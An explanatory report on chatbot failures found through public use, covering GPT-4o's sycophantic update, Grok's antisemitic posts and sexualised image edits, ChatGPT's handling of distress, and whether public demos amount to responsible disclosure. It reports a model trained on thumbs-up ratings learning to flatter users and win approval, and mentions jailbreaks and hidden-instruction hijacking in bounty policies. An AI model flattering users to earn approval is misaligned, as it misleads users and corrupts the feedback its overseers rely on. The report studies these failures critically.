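| Messages per day | Average time to first report | Harmful outputs up to first report | Harmful outputs during the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 days | 10 | 1.5 |
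| 10 million | 5 hours | 10 | 150 |
| 1 billion | 3 minutes | 10 | 15,000 |

In the small demo, most of the harm happens before anyone complains, so the developer should focus on noticing failures. In the largest service, nearly all of it happens afterwards, so the developer needs a way to switch the model off while it looks for the cause. The table also supports releasing a new version to a few users first. A company with a billion messages a day could start with 1 percent of them. It would wait about five hours for the first report instead of three minutes, but only 150 harmful outputs would occur during the fix instead of 15,000.

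These figures assume that failures are independent, that they are equally severe, and that one report is enough to convince the developer, none of which is quite true. Once somebody posts a trick that makes a chatbot misbehave, thousands of people may copy it. One reply that helps a person plan a suicide is worse than many rude ones. A developer also can't act on every complaint, since many are mistaken, as BlenderBot's flags showed. If it takes a hundred reports to convince the developer, a thousand harmful outputs will occur first.

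### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored the update for two days and had concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

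OpenAI began the rollback three days after the full release, which is fairly quick. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short failure could reach many of them. OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many harmful replies the update produced.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its benchmarks generally looked good, but none of the ones it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more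 weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons probably helped cause the problem as well as hide it. During this stage of training, the model writes replies, and training makes those that score highly on a combination of signals more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on these ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on it.

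A defender of public testing can point out that the wide release revealed a failure the automated tests had missed, but expert testers had noticed something before the release. Investigating their doubts for a few more days would only have delayed an update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle. The A/B test shows that testing with real users doesn't necessarily reveal failures if the developer only asks whether they are pleased.

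OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its test results are good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch. The volunteers will help most if OpenAI reads their written comments as well as counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It replies publicly to people through an account on Musk's social network, X. On 8 July 2025 the account posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting, and called itself "MechaHitler".

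Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update accidentally restored old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then tended to answer hateful posts with more hateful content. Staff noticed the next morning, and xAI disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. That puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff noticed.

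xAI briefly made the testing defence while it was removing the posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes its statement that "thanks to the millions of users on X" it could quickly identify problems and update the model. Users did make the failure obvious, but a much smaller test could have found it before the update went live. If even one reply in a hundred was affected, 500 trial replies to ordinary posts would have had a 99 percent chance of revealing the problem.

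Counting Grok's posts also understates exposure, because thousands of people can read one post on X. In an ordinary chat, usually only the user sees the reply.

It is less clear when xAI fixed the problem. The company said it had removed the old instructions and restructured the system. But on 12 July Musk wrote, in a post reproduced by Maginative, that several hours of work on the system prompt (the chatbot's standing instructions) had not solved it. He blamed "garbage" in the underlying model and expected a later model to be much better. If Musk was right, xAI had removed the instructions that triggered the problem within a day, but not the model's underlying tendency. A company can truthfully report a fast fix to the instructions while that tendency remains.

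### Grok's image editing

Grok's next major failure came from an image tool attached to the chatbot. This makes it imperfect evidence about language models, but outsiders measured it unusually well.

The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature that could alter photographs of real people. Users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in public. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, and a fourteenfold increase after posts by X's owner doesn't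 fit that assumption.

The best-known estimate of the damage is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the estimate, which comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had produced. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65 percent, as sexualised, and CCDH applied that share to the total. It scaled up the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample in the same way.

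The sample is large enough for the main estimate of 3 million, which chance alone would move by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise, with a plausible range of 19,000 to 28,000.

The doubts are about what CCDH counted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says that CCDH included images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and did not look at the prompts. According to a report carried by Newswav, CCDH could not tell whether an image was an edited photograph or showed an invented person, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented. It is also uncertain how much of the sample people checked. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed",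 which does not fit well with the description of the analysis as AI-assisted.

The 3 million is therefore not a count of people whom Grok undressed without their consent. But the Times reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Its reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

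### Noticing was not the problem

Outsiders spotted the abuse almost at once. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, estimated that on 31 December Grok was posting roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute among the images the company was monitoring, Indicator reported. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53 percent contained people in minimal clothing.

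The company responded in steps:

- By 3 January a post from Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. The chatbot writes posts for that account itself, so this may not have been a decision by anyone at xAI.
- On 4 January X publicly committed itself to acting against illegal content.
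- On 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, X restricted the image tool to paying users. The number of images fell sharply.
- On 14 January X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

The Times cautiously estimated that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, it would have posted about 800,000 in the four days between X's commitment and the first restriction. The daily numbers varied, so this total is rough, but it shows that detecting a failure quickly achieves little when the company leaves the tool running.

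The later steps also had gaps. They applied to Grok on X but not to its separate app and website. Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked it to sexualise the images, often adding that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

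A closed test could easily have found this failure, and the public release mainly revealed how many people wanted abusive images. CIR's *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by a research group, examined 1,625 requests for such images from one hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade people. The group collected requests by keyword, which would make them look more alike than they were. Still, a tester who typed the obvious request a few times would have seen the problem, and the rivals' refusals show that a safeguard was feasible.

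Staffing may help explain both the missing safeguards and the slow response. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). X had also published three annual reports on the risks of its services without assessing Grok in any of them.

Stopping new images did not remove the old ones. Gilmour (2026) reported in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January. CCDH also found that images remained available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts. The women and children in the pictures were bystanders, and the harm to them continues as long as people can find the images. The formula for exposure covers only the period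 before the fix, so it understates this kind of harm.

### Distress and emotional dependence

People needed no special knowledge to see that Grok's posts and pictures were wrong. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to notice, because the person affected may enjoy every conversation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society put the first two groups at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The third group would also be about 1.2 million, and some people belong to more than one group.

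These figures show how many people a rare kind of bad reply could reach. They count people in distress, most of whom may have received a good reply. They don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are mentally ill or suicidal.

OpenAI's tests of the replies are better evidence of failure. It built sets of difficult conversations and checked whether each reply met its standards.

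| Difficult conversations about | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar crises | 27% met the standard | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so its results do not show that half of all ordinary conversations about loneliness went badly in August. It estimated that, in real use, the October model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI was evaluating its own models, and the clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Even so, the improvement within about two months suggests that OpenAI could fix many of the failures once it measured them.

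OpenAI had long-standing tests for suicide and self-harm, but it did not add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models until October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5.

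The delay was at most three years, because the way people used ChatGPT changed. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had not seen as much use for deeply personal advice even a year earlier. But the company had noticed part of the problem before October. In May it was already researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its launch decisions, which accounts for some of the delay.

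These failures also surface slowly because they can take a long conversation to appear. In a post about users in crisis, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards so that they would remain reliable in long conversations, and studying how to make them work across several conversations. A tester who sends one alarming message and gets a helpline number in reply has not checked whether the safeguards still work at the hundredth message, and neither has a visitor who tries a demo for ten minutes.

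### Why users don't report it

Users' ratings can mislead a developer looking for this kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It assessed the conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's view of reality, value judgments or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

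When the distortion seemed to have actually happened, conversations that had distorted a user's view of reality still had above-average ratings, but those that had distorted value judgments or actions scored much lower than average. One explanation is that people regret things they did on a chatbot's advice but don't know when their beliefs are false. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies, so the study can't establish that people preferred the harmful parts.

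A silent failure has a very small d. These ratings suggest that it can be worse than a small d implies, because some affected users signal to the developer that all is well. If the developer trains on those signals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the failure may become more common.

### False advice

It is harder to say when false advice is noticed. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT invented facts when it opened the research preview in 2022, so in one sense the problem was known from the start. But people can know this without knowing which answers are wrong. A user who receives a plausible but incorrect drug dose may never find out, or may find out months later and not connect the consequences with the chatbot.

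OpenAI treated this familiar failure less strictly than some others. In May 2025, two and a half years after the preview opened, it acknowledged that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track overall progress, not to block a launch directly. It then promised to count both among the problems that could stop a launch. More public use would not have shortened the delay, because the company already knew about the failure.

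Experts can quickly detect false advice in their own fields, as scientists did during Galactica's three days online. But the people who most need a chatbot's advice are usually the least able to check it. A developer could pay doctors, lawyers or tax advisers to check a random sample of answers, and so estimate an error rate in addition to collecting complaints.

### What a record of quick fixes leaves out

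Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, xAI disabled Grok after 16 hours, and OpenAI began its rollback after three days. Cases like these include only failures that somebody noticed, so a developer who cites them as evidence that the public finds failures quickly can show very little about the failures people tend to miss.

If the same failure occurs once in 200,000 messages but users report only one case in 10,000, an average of 10,000 harmful outputs will occur by the first report. A service with a billion messages a day would reach that number in two days, although one odd complaint would probably go unnoticed among the others. A demo with 100,000 messages a day would need about 55 years.

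A developer can check messages itself instead of relying on complaints. If reviewers read 10,000 random messages a day and recognise the failure whenever they see it, they will find the first case after about 20 days, however rarely users report it. By then, the small demo would have produced about ten harmful outputs, and the service with a billion messages a day would have produced 100,000.

Software can scan every message, but when failures are rare, most of its alarms are false. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and a scanner correctly classifies 99 percent of both harmful and harmless messages, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for each harmful message it catches. People still have to read the flagged messages, and they can recognise only the kinds of harm they know about.

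A developer that cites how fast it notices and fixes failures as a safeguard should measure that time from the first harmful output. Once it knows what the failure looks like, it can search its stored conversations for earlier cases. If it counts from the first complaint instead, a failure that went unnoticed for a year and was then fixed in an afternoon will be recorded as lasting only an afternoon.

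## Is a public demo a kind of responsible disclosure?

Computer security has long had rules, known as responsible disclosure, about who should hear of a failure first and how long the maker may take to fix it. OpenAI borrowed the term for its handling of GPT-2. A defender of public demos can borrow it too, since a developer that lets everyone see its model's faults is at least not hiding them. But security researchers devised the rules for ordinary software, and chatbots differ from it in ways that matter here.

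### How disclosure works in computer security

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious web page can take over a popular browser. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell*, a guide from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes the finder of such a flaw from the vendor that makes the software, the deployers who run it, and the public. Sometimes a coordinator passes information between them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, follows a well-known version of the process:

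1. The finder reports the flaw to the maker privately. This protects users while the maker works on a fix, because criminals can't learn of the flaw from the report.
2. The maker has 90 days. If it has not fixed the flaw by then, the team publishes the details anyway. The deadline protects users from a maker that would rather ignore the problem.
3. If the maker ships a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days. This protects people who have not yet installed it.
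4. The team publishes the details. Other programmers can then avoid the same mistake, and outsiders can check the fix.

The team added the 30 days because updating software can take weeks in a complex corporate network, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021). In July 2025 the team also began a trial of early notices. Within about a week of each report, it publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). The public learns that the maker has something to fix, but attackers learn very little.

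The rules of responsible disclosure assume that people are already using the faulty software and that somebody can repair it. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers if the people running the software have no remedy.

### The developer is both finder and source

Calling a public demo disclosure may mean that the developer is warning the public about what such models can do, admitting one model's known faults, or letting outsiders check its account of the model. A demo could achieve any one of these without the others, so each needs its own defence.

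A public demo is hard to defend as responsible disclosure because an unreleased chatbot puts no visitor in danger. Its faults reach the public only when the developer opens the demo, whereas a browser flaw endangers users even if the researcher who found it keeps quiet.

The developer is both the finder and the source of the faults, so it has nobody to tell privately and no independent finder to set it a deadline. By contrast, OpenAI has a five-stage plan for flaws its models find in other people's software, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). That plan resembles ordinary disclosure because the finder and the maintainers are different people.

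Responsible disclosure can work in the usual way for language models when an outsider finds a flaw and reports it to the developer. Researchers at Google, for example, told OpenAI privately about a flaw in ChatGPT and waited 90 days before publishing it. In that case, the disclosure was the researchers' report, not OpenAI's decision to open ChatGPT to the public.

### A demo as a warning

The best argument for using a demo as a warning is that people ignore written warnings. When OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing, many researchers dismissed its warnings of danger as publicity. Developers can also choose brilliant samples to impress people or mild failures to reassure them. In a demo, a visitor can ask a chatbot about their own career and get an invented biography, which is evidence the developer didn't choose.

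This is a good objection to selected samples, but a developer can publish random ones, with the prompts and the number of failures. The developer could also let an outside group choose the prompts. Such a report would inform people without giving them access to the model. It would be less vivid than a demo, but a demo can mislead visitors too. Even at the higher failure rate that paid readers found for BlenderBot 3, about nine in ten people who read ten messages would see nothing wrong.

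A warning also has to tell people something new that they can act on. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out how to judge whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They ask whether attackers can use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway. They also ask whether defenders already knew, how many more people would look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

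Disclosure works well for software flaws because the maker can often write a patch in weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system in each building.

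Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are even harder to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Telling everyone to distrust what they hear or read may also make them stop believing what is true. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They didn't weigh the other benefits of publishing research, such as scientific progress.

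They also showed how freely people had borrowed arguments from security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay over GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he later published his own team's model, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. One of the two students who recreated GPT-2 contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws. But that month gives programmers time to write a patch, and it is too short to change how much readers trust fluent text.

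The usual defense of publishing a model is that it helps people build detectors for its output. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly for this purpose. But a propagandist with the same detector could keep only the articles it missed. When the team removed the articles its detector had caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

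The argument applies less strongly to a demo than to published weights. The BlenderBot 3 demo gave attackers little help, but it was also of little use as a warning to defenders, because Tay had already shown that chatbots could be offensive. Other developers gained more from users' conversations with the bot, which Meta published separately.

Shevlane and Dafoe's closest example to the early demos is in an appendix on unintended harm. They imagine a text generator prone to profane or racist output, and point out that its makers could delay publication until they have solved the problem. A defender of the demos can answer that the problem may never be completely solved, which is a fair reason not to demand perfection. If the defender says instead that the makers need the public's conversations to make progress, that justifies the demo as a test rather than as a warning.

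### A demo as an admission

A more modest claim is that a demo is honest about known faults. All chatbots make mistakes, and a company can use advertising to hide them until customers depend on the product. Meta was more candid about BlenderBot 3 than many companies are when they launch products. It warned visitors about the chatbot's faults, gave a failure rate, and let them try it themselves.

But Meta could have published the warning and the fault rate, which were the honest part of the disclosure, without the demo. The demo let visitors see the faults for themselves, but they could not tell from a few conversations how common the faults were.

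When a security flaw is disclosed, users can usually do something about it, such as install a fix. Visitors to a demo can't, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer can change the model for everybody at once, so no 30-day wait is needed, but users have to take the fix on trust. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observe that users of such services often can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders can't reproduce a problem once the developer has changed the model.

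Many faults also have no complete fix. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws that the organisation finds in other companies' models, uses "security vulnerability" only for serious weaknesses with a specific and feasible technical fix. Most of the problems that Transluce assesses fall into a separate category, behavioural flaws.

Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Some errors are so bad that even one is unacceptable, but for many faults the useful information is how often they occur, and the best available fix is to make them less frequent.

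### A demo as a check on the developer

The most persuasive of the three claims is that a demo lets outsiders check the developer's account. According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, developers advertise safety based on internal red-teaming but do not release evaluations that others can repeat. A written report can't fully address this complaint, because the developer writes it. Scientists needed only a few days of access to Galactica to contradict Meta's advertising.

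The claim depends on whether outsiders may test the model properly. Anyone who tested how BlenderBot 3 responded to hostile users was breaking Meta's terms. The problem is wider than Meta. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Other researchers chose milder topics to avoid trouble, or shared their findings only with close contacts. These last observations come from informal discussions among researchers, so they don't show how common the problem was.

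The paper proposed two protections. A legal safe harbor would stop companies from suing people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. A technical safe harbor would stop companies from suspending those testers' accounts. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or give reasons for each suspension and hear appeals. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting these protections in March 2024.

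Outsiders using a demo can disprove a claim that the model never does something by finding one example. But even with these protections, they can't check a claim about how often ordinary users see a failure without a random sample of ordinary conversations, which only the developer has. Publishing that sample or giving embedded assessors access to it would be a better check than opening another demo.

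### Disclosure systems for AI

Cattell and colleagues proposed a system called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so the developer must first write down both. The intent covers what the system is for and how well it should work. The developer of a program that detects malicious files might state that it misses one in ten. The scope lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within about a year.

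A user who finds a flaw then submits the inputs, the outputs, and an explanation of how they conflict with the stated intent and scope. The developer can accept the report, reject it, or ask for more data. If the developer rejects it, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which can see the developer's confidential data. If the developer accepts it, the system keeps the examples and tests later versions on them in case the flaw returns.

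The panel supplies the independence that a demo lacks. But a developer can reduce the number of reportable flaws by promising very little. If Meta had listed offensive replies as a known problem, nobody could have reported one as a flaw. If it had instead promised that paid readers would find no more than, say, 0.2 percent of messages inappropriate, outsiders could have used the published conversations to show that Meta had broken its promise. The proposal limits evasion by adding any sufficiently common use to the scope, even if the developer never intended it.

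*To Err is AI* (2024) describes a trial of the system on a language model at that year's DEF CON security conference. Participants received a statement of the model's intent and scope, prepared reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The trial showed that the system was workable, but a conference lasts only a few days and attracts people who enjoy finding flaws. The trial gives less evidence about whether a company would accept a panel's rulings on its main product.

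Another problem is that a trick for getting past one chatbot's safeguards may work on several others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that pass each report to everyone who has subscribed to the relevant tag. Meta, for example, could receive every report about a particular version of Llama.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve reporting systems and judged that flaw reporting for AI was "decades behind" flaw reporting for software. Only three of the twelve accepted anonymous reports. Reporters were asked for 7 to 53 pieces of information, depending on the form, and the researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

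Their remedy is a single form with six required questions, which can send a report to many developers, security bodies and incident databases at once. It accepts any kind of flaw, whether or not it has hurt anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several organisations committed to receiving reports. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

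### What developers accept

By 2025 many AI companies had a way for outsiders to report security problems, but it often didn't cover the problems public demos are notorious for. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 percent of the companies had no reporting channel and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI risks. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded particular problems.

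| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a copy of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions that hijack the model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting past the safeguards (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Companies welcomed reports that fit the security model and often rejected reports about what the chatbot says. The numbers are small, but the pattern is plausible. Some companies had sensible reasons, such as that nobody could reproduce or fix the problem. But those reasons also weaken the case for calling a demo disclosure, because a visitor who finds an invented fact may have nowhere to report it as a flaw.

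OpenAI later widened its rules. In March 2026, it opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws, including hidden text that takes control of a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. Other problems that lead directly to user harm may qualify, but only if OpenAI could take specific steps to fix them.

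OpenAI tests more serious dangers in private. In July it turned a bounty for defeating its biology safeguards into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. In November it raised the maximum reward in its main bug bounty to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). These are reasonable priorities, but an outsider who finds that a chatbot is consistently rude to one ethnic group may struggle to fit that finding into any of the three programmes.

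Legal protection for researchers has also spread. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a safe harbor for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith, and to support them if someone else sues. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) describes tighter control at the largest developers. OpenAI selected a network of outside red-teamers. Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities in its disclosure policy, but asked to coordinate the timing.

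Piao and colleagues found that 65 percent of the policies that mentioned AI gave response times, compared with 31 percent of the others. Promises to answer reports quickly have become harder to keep because AI tools now let people write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reports that GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after receiving a large number of such reports. Google's bounty for open-source software has had the same problem, and Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that poor submissions make real flaws harder to spot.

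### What would make a demo disclosure

Opening a web page is not enough. A developer that wants to call a public demo responsible disclosure should meet four conditions:

- **It lists the known faults beforehand.** The list should give measured rates where they exist, explain how the developer measured them, and say which faults it does not expect to fix.
- **It provides a reporting channel.** The channel should accept the faults that the demo is likely to show, including rude and false replies. Bystanders should be able to use it without an account, and the terms should permit honest attempts to make the model fail.
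- **It promises a response time.** Ninety days is too long for a live demo, because visitors keep encountering the fault. A developer might promise to assess serious reports within a day and, within a week, to fix the fault, switch off the affected feature, or add the fault to the public list.
- **It publishes the findings.** These should include the faults it could not fix and the reports it rejected, with reasons.

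The developer can publish its findings in stages. A failure rate is almost useless to an attacker, so the developer can publish it immediately. It should wait for a fix before publishing a trick that defeats the safeguards, and it should tell other developers before the public. An independent panel should settle disputes and enforce the deadline for disclosure, because otherwise the developer can extend it whenever a fix proves difficult.

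BlenderBot 3 came closer to these conditions than the other early demos, but Meta promised no response time, and the complaint button did not help people the chatbot had insulted while talking to someone else. Scientists could not learn from Galactica's disclaimers how often its references were false.

Meeting the four conditions makes a demo more honest and more useful to outsiders. But a developer could meet all four with a private beta and a public report, so meeting them doesn't show that the general public had to be the testers.

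## Have the people exposed agreed to take part in a test?

When Yannic Kilcher's bots posted hate speech on 4chan, Lauren Oakden-Rayner rewrote the project as a proposal to an ethics board. In that proposal, a bot would post 30,000 discriminatory comments on a forum with many underage users and members of the groups it insulted, without informing users or asking for their consent. Mellor (2022), in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'*, adds that the bots wrote about a tenth of all posts on the board while they ran, so regular users could hardly avoid them.

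The charge of testing people without their agreement is strong against bots that posed as people. It applies less clearly to a web page that visitors open knowing they will talk to a chatbot.

### What an ethics board asks

An ethics board is a committee that must approve a study on human subjects before it begins. A national commission set out the principles behind American boards in the 1979 Belmont Report (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*).

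Respect for persons means that people enter research voluntarily and with adequate information, and that those who can't fully decide for themselves get extra protection. Beneficence means doing as much good and as little harm as possible. The commission accepted that researchers may have to expose people to risk to learn what is harmful, but somebody must then judge whether the knowledge is worth the risk. The same need to learn what is harmful is the main defence of public demos. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. If a chatbot insults a religious minority during a test and the developer uses the results to sell everyone a more polite chatbot, the test distributes those burdens and benefits unfairly, even if every visitor agreed to the terms.

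Federal regulations called the Common Rule turn these principles into requirements. In van de Poel's summary, researchers must minimise risks, keep them in proportion to the benefits, choose subjects equitably, and obtain and document informed consent. They must also monitor the data and protect privacy and vulnerable subjects.

A board might well approve some demos. The regulations define minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life. Adults who use social media often see rude remarks, so a board could reasonably decide that an occasionally rude chatbot poses minimal risk. It would be harder to justify that decision for a chatbot that gives plausible but false medical advice. Oakden-Rayner was probably right that no board would have approved Kilcher's plan, but the same criticism doesn't apply to every public demo.

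### Why the rules seldom reach companies

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). It applies mainly through funding. Health Information & the Law explains that researchers can't spend federal funds on human subjects research unless they meet the rule's requirements. A university team with a federal grant would therefore need a review board's approval to run a chatbot study, while a company that pays for the same study itself usually would not.

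A company can also argue that its demo isn't research. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and the company can say it only wants to improve its own product. A developer that defends its demo as research can't easily say this. Meta, for example, published BlenderBot 3's conversations and a paper on what it had learned from them, so other developers could use the results. The more convincingly a developer defends its demo as a test, the more the demo looks like something a board should review, even if the law doesn't require it.

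The Belmont Report supports review in such cases. The commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied at an early stage, though it did not count every new procedure as research. It also recommended review for any activity that includes an element of research.

These rules would give bystanders little protection even if they applied. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them or from identifiable private records. Someone who sees a screenshot of a chatbot's racist reply is not a subject, because nobody is studying them.

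Companies also routinely run A/B tests on their users. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that when researchers run such tests on social media, users give no consent and rarely know about the experiment. The risk is usually minimal because most tests compare messages or formats, but it may be more than minimal when the two versions are chatbots that respond differently to a suicidal user.

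### What a click can cover

A click like the one Meta required of BlenderBot 3's visitors shows that they accepted the terms, but not that they read them or understood that they were joining a test. Terms of use also combine several agreements, such as limits on the company's liability and permission to keep conversations, and visitors have to accept them all at once. Meta at least made one agreement separate, by publishing conversations only from visitors who had agreed to share them.

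A good notice can tell people that the page is a test and who will read the conversations, as well as listing the known faults and explaining how to report others. A developer could also ask visitors a question or two afterwards to check that they had understood, which would take them a few seconds.

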